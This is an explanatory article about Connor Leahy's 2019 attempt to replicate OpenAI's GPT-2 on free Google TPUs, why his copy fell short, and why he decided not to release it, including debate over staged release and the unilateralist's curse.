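# Connor Leahy's 2019 copy of GPT-2 and his decision not to release it

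## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and Google's free TPUs

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had copied GPT-2, a computer model that writes text. OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that built it, was keeping the full version private because it feared misuse. Leahy said he would put his copy online on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. A week later he decided not to release it. The copy turned out to be much weaker than he had believed.

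Two earlier decisions made the episode possible. OpenAI had published a description of GPT-2 and part of its code but withheld the finished model. Google had set up a programme in 2017 that gave outsiders free time on its machine-learning chips.

### GPT-2 and its weights

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. To write, it picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, found through links that users of the forum site Reddit had posted and other users had approved. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes output that could stay coherent for a page or more. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical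 subjects. It also sometimes repeated itself or wrote about fires burning under water.

A model like GPT-2 is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, text is run through the calculation over and over, and the numbers are adjusted slightly each time to improve the predictions. Their final values are called the weights. OpenAI made GPT-2 in four sizes, ranging from 117 million parameters (117M) to 1.5 billion (1.5B).

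The GPT-2 paper explains the design and the training data, so a competent reader knows how to build a similar model but still has to collect the text and pay for the training. Someone who downloads the weights can skip both steps and generate text the same day. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a small collection of their own text. OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews and got a model that could write reviews with a chosen star rating.

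### The release timetable

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper, the weights of the smallest model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the training code, the dataset and the three larger sets of weights, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. OpenAI announced only in May that it would release the larger models one after another, a plan it called "staged release". MIT Technology Review described the May announcement as a revision of OpenAI's stance. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own later account, treats February as the first stage of a single nine-month process. During that period OpenAI corrected some of its parameter counts and released the third model under the new figure, 774M.

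| Size | OpenAI's later count | Release of the weights | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 124M | 14 February 2019 | Paper and code for generating text |
| 345M | 355M | May 2019 | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| 762M | 774M | 20 August 2019 | First version of the social-impacts report; a template contract for sharing models |
| 1.5B | 1,558M | 5 November 2019 | A detector for GPT-2 text; updated report |

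Between stages, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave four outside institutions access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 345M model scored 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the 1.5B model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the 1.5B model. Other findings weighed against release. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the 1.5B model's output, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

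OpenAI reported no strong evidence of actual misuse. This is some evidence that spammers and trolls were not misusing the model, since they tend to talk in public, but much weaker evidence about intelligence services, whose work Solaiman and colleagues conceded they could hardly observe. By November, other groups had already published larger language models. OpenAI still completed its staged release, saying it wanted to give the field a complete test case.

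### Why OpenAI held the model back

In its February post, OpenAI listed four uses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. People could already do all of these by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model that writes passable text on any subject would make them cheaper by letting one person do the work of many.

The worry had grown inside OpenAI during 2018, as staff tried successive versions and asked outsiders whether they should fear a text equivalent of deepfakes. Some advised against a release before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, a senior member of staff generated fake stories about Theresa May and Brexit and was startled by how good they had become.

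The second aim, which had less to do with GPT-2 itself, was to test a publication norm, a shared expectation among researchers about what to publish, when and to whom. Biologists and computer security researchers had argued about such norms for years, while machine-learning researchers published nearly everything by default. In its February post, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". In later interviews, OpenAI staff spoke more openly about the decision's symbolism. They expected progress to speed up, and they thought researchers had to start practising restraint while it still looked slightly ridiculous in order to be ready when it mattered.

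OpenAI gave both reasons at once, and much of the quarrel that followed was between people responding to different ones. Preventing spam and fake news justified the decision only if GPT-2 was dangerous, while building a habit could justify it even if GPT-2 was harmless.

OpenAI also acted with some haste. In January 2019, Google researchers had published a post about a related design and listed generating realistic long articles among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff concluded that others would soon release such models in the usual way, and they wanted to frame the discussion first.

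### The first objections

Many machine-learning researchers were critical of OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, while people in AI policy mostly approved, according to *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation about Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University.

Many researchers thought the advance was too ordinary to justify secrecy. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, wrote on the blog *Approximately Correct* that February that GPT-2 was good work of a kind that any of tens of equally strong laboratories might produce within a month or two. Another researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on one test by 0.8 points of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The figure was correct for that test, a set of Wikipedia articles on which the record moved from 18.3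 to 17.48, but it was one of the narrower margins in OpenAI's results. On LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, perplexity fell from 99 to 8.6.

Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, agreed that there was no real algorithmic leap but thought the dismissal missed the point. He had helped develop some of the methods behind such models and had been warning about their misuse for a while. He thought the hard part of a technology is usually showing that something can be done, and that OpenAI had just shown it.

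Critics also accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. It had briefed selected journalists under embargo, which The Next Web described as normal practice, so many headlines about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. Lipton thought OpenAI had probably orchestrated the coverage, though he allowed that its staff might also be sincerely worried. Even a sincere laboratory would have met this suspicion, because to justify withholding a model it has to say that the model can do something new and powerful, and in a field that competes for credit that claim is also a boast.

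The most practically important complaint was about access. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, told The Verge for *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019) that the decision had put academics "at a big disadvantage". Hugh Zhang argued in an open letter in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), that secrecy was the wrong defence. Zhang separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but people who know photographs can be faked are much harder to fool. On this view, wide access to GPT-2 would itself help protect people. Zhang accepted that a short delay might sometimes be sensible and suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date.

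Howard argued that withholding the model would not stop a government from planning a disinformation campaign, because it could afford to train its own copy. A small group trying to detect such a campaign could not. In OpenAI's later report, Solaiman and colleagues partly agreed, since they expected staged release to affect mainly attackers of low and middling skill. Howard still thought a delay would provide a useful couple of months of warning, and in the end he declined to say whether OpenAI should release the model.

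OpenAI addressed concerns about access through partnerships, which Lawfare credited with easing the disadvantage to smaller institutions. The partnerships helped only modestly. OpenAI had four partners, each added after long negotiation, and its standard contract required them to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

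### Why everyone else had to wait too

Staged release delays access to a model's capabilities only until somebody else publishes an equivalent model. After that, withholding the original no longer protects anyone, because people who want the capability can download the other version. This becomes more likely as more groups become able to make a copy. If ten groups can make one and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is about 65%.

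Copying GPT-2 required code, data and computing power. OpenAI had released much of the code. It had not released the dataset, but the text came from the public web and OpenAI had described how it chose the pages. That left computing power, which would have cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 from a commercial cloud provider.

Howard estimated a cost at the upper end of that range the day after the announcement. GPT-2's predecessor had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors, the chips most laboratories used for training. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. A rented server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost around $50,000. Trial and error might double that. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about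 $20,000. This was an outsider's guess, but it gives the right idea of the cost, which was too high for most individuals but low for a company or a well-funded university group.

OpenAI's February post acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work and claimed only to limit how many would do so at first. Getting those researchers to wait was difficult. At ICML, one of the field's main conferences, the more than 1,000 papers accepted in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations, and over half had only university authors. A university has little power to stop its staff from publishing, and their careers depend on publication. OpenAI often could not find out who was working on a copy. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they were "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts", because laboratories keep unpublished work private. By August OpenAI had nonetheless spoken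 with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and its promised six-month follow-up, *GPT-2* (2019), called coordination "difficult, but possible".

### The TensorFlow Research Cloud

The cost of compute was the main limit on how many people could copy GPT-2, and Google had already removed that cost for some people. A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is Google's own chip for machine learning. *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud* (Stone, 2017) announced in May 2017 that Google would give researchers free access to 1,000 Cloud TPU devices, each able to perform up to 180 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Zak Stone, a Google product manager, founded the programme, known as TFRC after Google's machine-learning software TensorFlow.

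Applicants did not need a university post. Google said it especially encouraged people with "non-traditional backgrounds", and in describing an October 2019 talk, *Great TensorFlow Research Cloud projects from around the world*, Stone named students and hobbyists among the beneficiaries. Google reviewed proposals on a rolling basis and looked for the most creative and ambitious. Successful applicants received limited time on the TPUs and could apply again for further projects.

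In return, Google wanted feedback on the chips and the programme, and it required participants to share their research through peer-reviewed papers, open-source code, blog posts or other open media. A separate scheme served companies that wanted to keep their work private. Participants did not have to publish a model's weights, since a blog post was enough. But the programme's stated purpose was to speed up open research, while OpenAI was asking the same community to slow one part of it down.

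Google later renamed the programme the TPU Research Cloud and began requiring participants to follow the company's AI principles. Google's *TPU Research Cloud* page later also offered a newer chip, which could perform up to 420 trillion operations a second. The programme still exists, though by May 2026 one of its sign-up forms had stopped accepting responses. Participants must pay for ordinary cloud services, such as storage for training data and a small virtual machine to drive the TPUs, but Google describes these costs as "generally minimal". For a student who was accepted, the programme could remove almost all of the largest expense in copying GPT-2.

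## How Leahy trained his copy and why it fell short

Leahy was among those who received free chips from TFRC. He was studying computer science at the Technical University of Munich, had taught himself machine learning in his spare time and had no funding. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), the technical post that accompanied his announcement, that he had never used a TPU or a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, before. He did most of the work in April and May 2019 on an old laptop in the university's computer lab, and estimated that the project took about 200 hours in total.

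OpenAI had published the code that defines the model, and Leahy later told an interviewer that this code was about 80% of what he needed. He still had to write the code that reads the training text and adjusts the weights. He thought most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same if someone had given them the computing power.

### From single chips to a pod

TFRC first lent Leahy several individual second-generation (v2) TPU devices without knowing what he wanted them for. Each device had four chips with two cores apiece, and he planned to link several together. According to Google's documentation, one TensorFlow component accepted a list of devices, but his program ran on one device and crashed on two. After hours of looking for his own mistake, he read the component's source code and found that Google had never written that feature.

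The intended solution was a pod, a group of many devices that Google has already connected. Leahy also needed newer chips, because a v2 core had too little memory for a 1.5B model. He had more or less given up when the TFRC team emailed to ask what he thought of the hardware. He sent detailed feedback, and the team asked whether he was working on any papers or blog posts. He replied that he had been trying to make GPT-2 but would need a whole pod, and they offered him one.

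He eventually used two pods at different times, a v2-256 and a v3-512. The second number in each name is the number of cores, according to Google Cloud's documentation. He spent a week on the v2-256 training a model slightly larger than 345M, which he named PrettyBig and put online. He then trained the 1.5B copy on the v3-512 for about a week, with interruptions. That pod was preemptible, so Google could take it back at any time.

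Leahy spent €600 to €800 of his own money on cloud services. Downloading and processing the text cost about €500, according to the README in *GPT2*, the code repository he published under the user name ConnorJL.

He valued the free computing power at around $43,000, a figure that is hard to reconstruct. At Google Cloud's July 2020 list prices, an uninterrupted week on the v3-512 would have cost about $86,000, or about $26,000 with the discount for preemptible devices. The week on the v2-256 would have added $32,000.

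The figure does match an estimate for OpenAI's own training run. Synced (2019), a news site covering AI, reported that OpenAI had used 256 v3 cores at $256 an hour but had not disclosed how long the run took. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a note quoted by Willison (2026), put it at 168 hours, which comes to $43,008. Leahy may have been pricing OpenAI's machine instead of his own, which was twice the size. By January 2026, Karpathy could spend about $73 to train a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests.

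### Why Google gave the computing power away

Leahy guessed that someone on the TFRC team found the project funny and wanted to see what would happen. Aaron Gokaslan, a graduate student at Brown University who trained another copy of GPT-2 that summer on free Google chips, offered a commercial explanation. Developers write the training code for a large model for one kind of chip, and adapting it to another takes work. If the first public copies of GPT-2 ran on TPUs, people who built on them would probably keep using TPUs instead of switching to Nvidia's graphics processors. For a few months TPUs were the easier choice, because training on them took much less extra code. In August 2019 Nvidia published its own code for training such models.

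The timing supports Gokaslan. TechTarget reported that Google opened a test version of its pods to the public in May 2019, in the same weeks that Leahy was working on his copy. The team's question about papers and blog posts suggests an interest in publicity, and the team gave him more computing time after his posts appeared. Leahy was not a special case. In Weights & Biases' *Pretraining a 124-M Parameter GPT-2 Language Model*, another TFRC user describes emailing the team in 2020 to ask for a pod and getting one with 128 cores the next day.

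According to Gokaslan, the head of the TFRC team asked him and his co-author to release their model quietly, to avoid headlines about Google handing out dangerous computing power. Both explanations for Google's support come from students who received the chips, not from Google. Both could be true, since an amused employee could have picked Leahy's project within a programme that existed partly to promote TPUs.

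### What Leahy had to guess

Like OpenAI, Leahy collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three approval points. His links were newer than OpenAI's, which stopped at December 2017, and he extracted the text with one program, while OpenAI had used two.

GPT-2 processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time (a token is a common word or a piece of a rarer one). Many web pages are shorter than that, and OpenAI had not explained how it combined them. Leahy guessed that it had joined them end to end with a marker between documents. He also added his own method, "longbiased", in which 70% of the time his program took only texts at least 512 tokens long. This may have changed little, since about 65% of the texts in the similar collection that the Weights & Biases post describes were already that long.

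He was also unsure about two training settings:

- **The learning rate** controls how far each step moves the weights. Training can become unstable if it is too high and very slow if it is too low. In the GPT-2 paper, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, wrote only that they had tuned it by hand for each model. The default in Leahy's code was 0.00025, reached gradually over the first 2,000 steps and then lowered again.
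- **Dropout** switches off a random share of the network's internal signals at each step, so that the model does not rely too heavily on any of them. Leahy's default was 10%.

### Fitting the model into memory

Leahy also used a different optimizer, the rule for adjusting the model's parameters during training. After each batch of text, the computer calculates a gradient for every parameter, which shows how a small change to that parameter would affect the model's error. Adam, the optimizer Leahy believed OpenAI had used, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It adjusts the parameter according to the first average divided by the square root of the second. This keeps the adjustments similar in size whether a parameter's gradients are usually large or small.

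At 4 bytes per number, one value for each of 1.5 billion parameters takes 6 GB, so Adam's two averages take 12 GB. The weights and gradients take another 6 GB each, which brings the total to 24 GB before counting the calculation's intermediate results. According to Google Cloud, one program could use 8 GB on a v2 core and 16 GB on a v3 core. A bigger pod does not help by itself, because each core usually holds a full copy of the model and the cores divide only the text. Storing each number in 2 bytes would halve the total to 12 GB, but Leahy still could not fit the model and Adam onto a v3. He wrote that he had no idea how OpenAI had managed it.

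He switched to Adafactor, an optimizer designed to save memory. A model's weights are mostly arranged in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and Adam stores an average squared gradient for every entry. Shazeer and Stern (2018), in *Adafactor*, proposed storing only the total of each row and each column. Adafactor then estimates any single entry from those totals:

estimate = row total × column total ÷ total of the whole table

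Suppose the averages are 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second. The first row adds up to 3, the first column to 4 and the whole table to 10, so the estimate for the top-left entry is 3 × 4 ÷ 10 = 1.2, while the true value is 1. The 1.5B model contains matrices of 1,600 by 6,400 weights. For each matrix, Adam stores 10.24 million averaged squares, while Adafactor stores only 1,600 + 6,400 = 8,000 numbers. In Leahy's code, Adafactor also dropped the other running average by default, so almost all of the 12 GB was no longer needed.

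Shazeer and Stern found that the method reduced quality only slightly. In English-to-German translation, Adam scored 25.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the full version of Adafactor scored 25.0. But those models trained in under two hours on a single TPU, so the result is weak evidence of how Adafactor would perform on a 1.5B language model. The TFRC user who wrote the Weights & Biases post remembered Adafactor doing about 5 perplexity points worse than a variant of Adam on the smallest GPT-2, possibly because of the settings.

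### How the copy scored

Leahy's first samples and scores gave a misleading picture of his model. About a week after the announcement, with help from OpenAI, he published corrected results in his *Addendum*. They are perplexities, calculated from the probability p that the model gave to each of the N words that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

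The table compares Leahy's results with the GPT-2 figures he published beside them and with the results for the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-2 paper.

| Test | Leahy's 1.5B copy | OpenAI's 117M | OpenAI's 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 43.79 | 29.41 | 18.67 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 109.47 | 35.13 | 8.63 |
| PTB (newspaper text) | 202.29 | 65.85 | 36.51 |

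Leahy wrote that he did not think his model was even as dangerous as 117M at generating text, and the scores support him. His copy had about 13 times as many parameters as 117M, but its perplexity was about 1.5 times as high on WikiText2 and three times as high on the other two tests. Small differences in method could not explain gaps this large. The GPT-2 paper gives slightly lower figures for the 1.5B model, 18.34 on WikiText2 and 35.76 on PTB, and Radford and colleagues lowered perplexity by only 2.5 to 5 points when they cleaned up oddities in the test texts. Compared with OpenAI's 1.5B model, the copy did worst on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use long passages of earlier text. The preference for long training texts had evidently not been enough to teach it to do this.

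Leahy had missed the problem partly because he had let his training and test data mix. A model can partly memorise text it has trained on, so a good score on that text does not show that it can predict new text. He also admitted using measures whose mathematics he did not understand. He did not say what the mistake was, but perplexity is easy to get wrong. Radford and colleagues averaged over the words or other standard units of each test, while GPT-2 predicts tokens. If a word averages 1.3 tokens, a perplexity of 10 per token equals about 20 per word.

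The samples he had published came from a version saved about halfway through training, so they did not show what the finished model could do. His code could not run evaluations on a pod, so users had to disable evaluation before training on one. Leahy wrote that he saw that his hardware matched OpenAI's and his code was close to the paper, and simply went ahead. He then "got cold feet" when he realised what he might have, and acted rashly.

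### What went wrong

In the addendum, Leahy wrote that he thought he had found the quirks that held the model back and that they were "easy to fix", but that he would leave them alone for now. In a later version of the README, he warned users that the code had not matched GPT-2's full performance. He said he did not know why and had not found a bug that could explain it. By then he had also changed the options for setting the weights' starting values, which suggests that he had suspected a problem there.

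Rowan Zellers, who led the team behind Grover, a similar model built to write fake news articles, thought Leahy had got nearly everything right. But he told an interviewer that Leahy had used too little data and probably missed some important training settings. Zellers thought Leahy could have done much better with another month and more money for collecting text.

*OpenGPT-2* describes a copy made at Brown by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, who also collected pages through Reddit links and used the same extraction program as Leahy. They started from Grover's code, kept most of its training settings and reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most tests. Leahy's way of collecting text was therefore probably not the main problem, although he may have collected too little of it. The Brown team's main advantage was having settings that another group had already found to work for a model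 of this size. Leahy had to find his own, and each full attempt took about a week on a borrowed pod.

Adafactor may have contributed to the shortfall, but the 5-point loss in the Weights & Biases post is small compared with gaps of 25 to 166 points. Leahy may also have trained the model too little. His pod was larger than OpenAI's, but he lost time to the interruptions, and OpenAI had not disclosed how long it had trained its own model.

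Even the smallest GPT-2 has remained hard to copy exactly. In *Reproducing GPT2 125M*, suzyahyah (2025) matched it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, but not on LAMBADA or in perplexity on Wikipedia text. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) trained three models that predicted web text slightly better than OpenAI's smallest. But after further training to follow instructions, the best of the three scored 19 out of 100, while OpenAI's scored 27. Thomas suspects that OpenAI trained for longer or had better text, but cannot check the text because OpenAI never published it. These shortfalls are much smaller than Leahy's. His 1.5B model did worse than the 117M model on all three tests, so it probably had a more basic fault in its code, settings or training.

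## Why Leahy announced a release and then refused it

Leahy published two posts on 6 June 2019. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* covered the engineering, and a much longer essay, "GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker", gave his reasons for wanting to publish the model. On 13 June he announced in "The Hacker Learns to Trust" that he would not publish it. Only a week had passed, although one admirer credited him with a month of reading comments and talking to people.

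### The offer of 6 June

Leahy planned to release the 1.5B weights on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He made the same offer at the start of the essay, where he asked readers for arguments against him, gave a Twitter account and an email address, and said he was happy to say "oops" and change course. This put the burden on his opponents, since he would release the weights if no one objected and he alone would judge whether an objection was convincing.

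Leahy had already posted the training code and PrettyBig, then the largest GPT-2 model anyone could download. This put him slightly ahead of OpenAI's timetable. The offer covered only the 1.5B weights.

### His case for release

Leahy had admired OpenAI before GPT-2. When OpenAI held the model back, he assumed the motive was corporate greed. He later told an interviewer that he had seen "a big entity that's hoarding information". He distrusted authority and called himself a curious hacker, meaning someone with technical skill who enjoys pushing at limits.

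The secrecy also made the project more attractive to Leahy. He thought OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, which would put off established researchers but made copying it "much cooler". This helps explain why he spent 200 hours on it, but it is not a reason for anyone else to want the weights published. It also suggests that OpenAI's warning could attract people like Leahy while discouraging more cautious groups.

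The essay's main public argument was about misinformation. According to a reader who summarised it that month, Leahy thought the technology might push people to deal better with false text online. He warned against relying on software to detect fakes, in a passage that many readers highlighted, because doing so only moves our trust from our own judgement to a machine. Hugh Zhang's comparison with Photoshop relied on a similar idea.

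The argument supports letting people see what machines can write. But OpenAI had already published samples and two of the smaller models, so releasing the 1.5B weights would have taught people only a little more. The argument also depends on readers learning to doubt machine-written text faster than spammers learned to exploit it, which was a guess in June 2019.

### The public response

The announcement drew responses from well outside machine learning, including messages from cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a critical comment from a Spanish website about motherhood. EEWorld, a Chinese electronics news site, reported that it prompted praise and long discussions on Twitter, and that several senior OpenAI researchers contacted Leahy. Leahy thought most of the people who responded wanted him to release the model. Rowan Zellers, whose team had built Grover, shared the post and argued that it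 reflected badly on staged release if even an undergraduate could copy the model. Nobody yet knew how weak the copy was, so the announcement hurt OpenAI's case before Leahy had released anything.

Leahy emailed OpenAI only at the same time as he published. In an online discussion of the episode, one commenter argued that he should have written privately first. If OpenAI did not answer within two or three days, he could have warned it that he would go public after another two or three. A defender replied that the public post had brought in Buck Shlegeris, the researcher who eventually changed Leahy's mind, which a private email could not have done. Shlegeris confirmed that he would not otherwise have talked to Leahy. The critic answered that Leahy could not have foreseen this and could still have published his reasoning after a private conversation.

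The critic was probably right. Leahy expected OpenAI to ignore him or turn hostile, but he could have found out in a few days by contacting them. That would probably also have exposed his faulty test results before the announcement, since OpenAI helped him correct them within the week.

### The call with OpenAI

The day after the announcement, Leahy talked on Skype for about an hour with Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, and Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. Leahy found them respectful and remembered Clark saying that they only wanted to give him information that would help him understand the situation.

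Clark went into more detail about misuse than OpenAI's February post had. He discussed the Russian disinformation campaign on social media during the annexation of Crimea, and gave Leahy some insight into how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy also learned that OpenAI had debated its decision internally much more than the post suggested.

The call weakened his distrust. He had imagined a behemoth and found people who were "just dudes", and he came away more worried about the harm a release might do. But he still leaned towards releasing the model. One weakness of the Crimea example as an argument for secrecy was that a government that wanted such a model could afford to train its own, as Jeremy Howard had pointed out in February.

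### The call with Buck Shlegeris

Leahy then spoke to Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI does theoretical research on how to build an AI system far more capable than people without it causing a disaster. Leahy greatly admired its work.

Shlegeris agreed with Leahy that releasing the model would probably not do much direct harm. He considered a tool for "babbling text" a small matter beside the much more powerful systems that might come later, but he worried about how researchers would behave when those systems arrived. A laboratory under pressure to release quickly may not take the time to make its system safe. Shlegeris saw OpenAI's staged release as an early step towards a norm of caution, and Leahy was about to break that norm in public.

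Leahy changed his mind at once. He told the interviewer there was a small chance the episode would become a case study in how the field sets its norms, and he did not want to become its "famous case" of someone who refused to cooperate. He wanted researchers who were unsure about a model to be able to take their time without anyone mocking them. He thought the existing rule was to publish everything or face ridicule, and that he had been "part of the problem".

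The argument has four premises:

1. Later AI systems may be dangerous enough that a hasty release would do serious harm.
2. Researchers need to develop habits of caution before such systems exist.
3. A well-known case of someone overriding another group's caution would weaken those habits.
4. Keeping this particular model private costs little.

The argument doesn't require GPT-2 itself to be dangerous, so Leahy could accept it while keeping most of his original views. If withholding a model has almost no downside, even a small chance of improving how the field handles a dangerous one may justify it.

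### How well the premises hold up

**Later systems may be dangerous.** This is a modest claim, but the timing of the danger matters. Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375* that technologists had made "very confident claims" about AI safety and policy in 2019. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark wrote that well-founded forecasts of AI risks tend to come true eventually, but that people are bad at predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He called this a big problem for anyone using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present. The premise is compatible with this criticism because it gives no date. But a habit that starts years too early has to last through many harmless models, and each false alarm gives researchers a reason to ignore the next warning.

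Researchers have to practise caution before they need it. In "The Hacker Learns to Trust", Leahy argued that careers and market share can depend on being first, so people who delay are at a disadvantage. That pressure would be hard to remove overnight. Biology offers a partial counterexample. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists, facing a specific danger, quickly agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. Machine learning had more groups to coordinate, and many could repeat each other's work from a published description, so its researchers had more reason to practise caution early.

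Leahy's announcement had already attracted enough attention that going through with the release could plausibly have damaged the norm of withholding weights. But his refusal could protect the norm only if others also held back, and a team at Brown University released its own copy in August. The norm also addressed only part of what Shlegeris feared, because a company can keep its weights private and still rush a product to market.

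Leahy wanted researchers to respect each other's safety concerns even when these turned out to be wrong. A laboratory could also abuse this norm by claiming safety concerns to protect its lead, which is close to what he had originally suspected OpenAI of doing. One commenter online asked whether only well-funded organisations should have access to the best models. OpenAI's promise to release the larger versions in stages partly answered this, because people could see whether it kept its word.

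**Little is lost by withholding this model.** This was true, mainly because the model was poor. Withholding a full-strength copy would have been a real loss to the researchers who complained that they could not study GPT-2. Even the poor copy had some possible uses. Leahy wrote in the *Addendum* that his weights might be a useful "shortcut", since someone could continue training from them and save computing power. The commenter who questioned the refusal thought hobbyists could also learn from the model. But Leahy's code and PrettyBig remained public, so they still had something to work with.

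### The unilateralist's curse

The reader who summarised Leahy's essay praised him for avoiding the "unilateralist's curse". The term comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which studies situations in which any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everyone. If the step is harmful, one actor who is too optimistic about the consequences is enough to make it happen, so harmful steps are taken too often.

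In the earlier example, ten groups each had an independent 10% chance of publishing. If publication is a mistake, all ten avoid it only about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), which is where the 65% came from. For N actors who each have a probability p of making the mistake, the formula is:

chance of at least one release = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In the paper's model, p depends on how harmful the step is. Each actor's estimate is the step's true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve. If the harm is as large as one standard deviation of those errors (a measure of their usual size), a single actor mistakes the step for a good one about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. The risk grows because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and the most optimistic estimate tends to be further from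 the truth in a larger group, even though the average estimate tends to be more accurate.

Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the problem:

- **Sharing information.** The actors compare evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which may resolve the disagreement.
- **Discounting one's own judgement.** An actor asks how good the step would look if everyone else able to take it had decided against it. In one version of the model, each of four actors should proceed only if the step looks better than neutral by a full standard deviation.
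- **Deferring to the group.** An actor keeps their own opinion but follows a shared rule or decision. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought".

Leahy used the first when he published his reasoning and invited replies. That changed some of his beliefs but did not settle the question. He ended up close to the third, since he wrote on 13 June that he still stood by most of his first essay but would not release the model.

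It is less clear which group he was deferring to. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor might go ahead only if most of those able to take the step would approve. Most people who responded to Leahy were in favour, but few of them could have trained such a model, and several groups that could were waiting for OpenAI. The paper also considers giving a vote to everyone affected, and leaves open who should get one.

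### Does the curse apply to GPT-2?

The curse applies only if release would be harmful. If release would do good, as Zhang believed, it helps to have many groups able to publish, because a few overcautious ones cannot stop the rest. Shlegeris thought a GPT-2 release would do little direct harm. The curse is therefore a better argument for a general habit of consulting others than for the claim that publishing GPT-2 would have been wrong.

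The paper's other assumptions fit the case imperfectly:

- **Everyone acts for the common good.** Leahy also wanted to do something forbidden, and researchers gain credit by publishing. These motives make an unwise release more likely than the model predicts.
- **The actors' errors are independent.** The groups copying GPT-2 had read the same OpenAI post and could watch what the others did. If ten actors always made the same mistake together, the risk in the earlier example would stay at 10%.
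- **It does not matter who acts.** For Shlegeris's argument it mattered a great deal, because a famous act of defiance would do more damage to a norm than a quiet upload.

Another objection is that people who defied the majority were often responsible for what we now regard as progress, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, presumably against the judgement of most colleagues with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, adds Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that anyone who wants to prevent an action should point to a specific harm.

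Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that modern science has lost much of its old bias against independent action, because it rewards originality and being first. That fits machine learning in 2019, when researchers were usually under pressure to publish. The demand for a specific harm is harder to answer in Leahy's case, because he was persuaded by an argument about harms from systems that did not yet exist.

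### Was the refusal only symbolic?

By 13 June Leahy knew that his copy performed worse than OpenAI's smallest model, which had been public since February. The commenter who raised the question of access called his refusal purely symbolic. The commenter argued that many hackers would have released the model without fuss, but that Leahy had written a long essay about its importance and then found that it did not work. Refusing on principle may have been the least embarrassing option and let him feel part of history, perhaps without his realising it.

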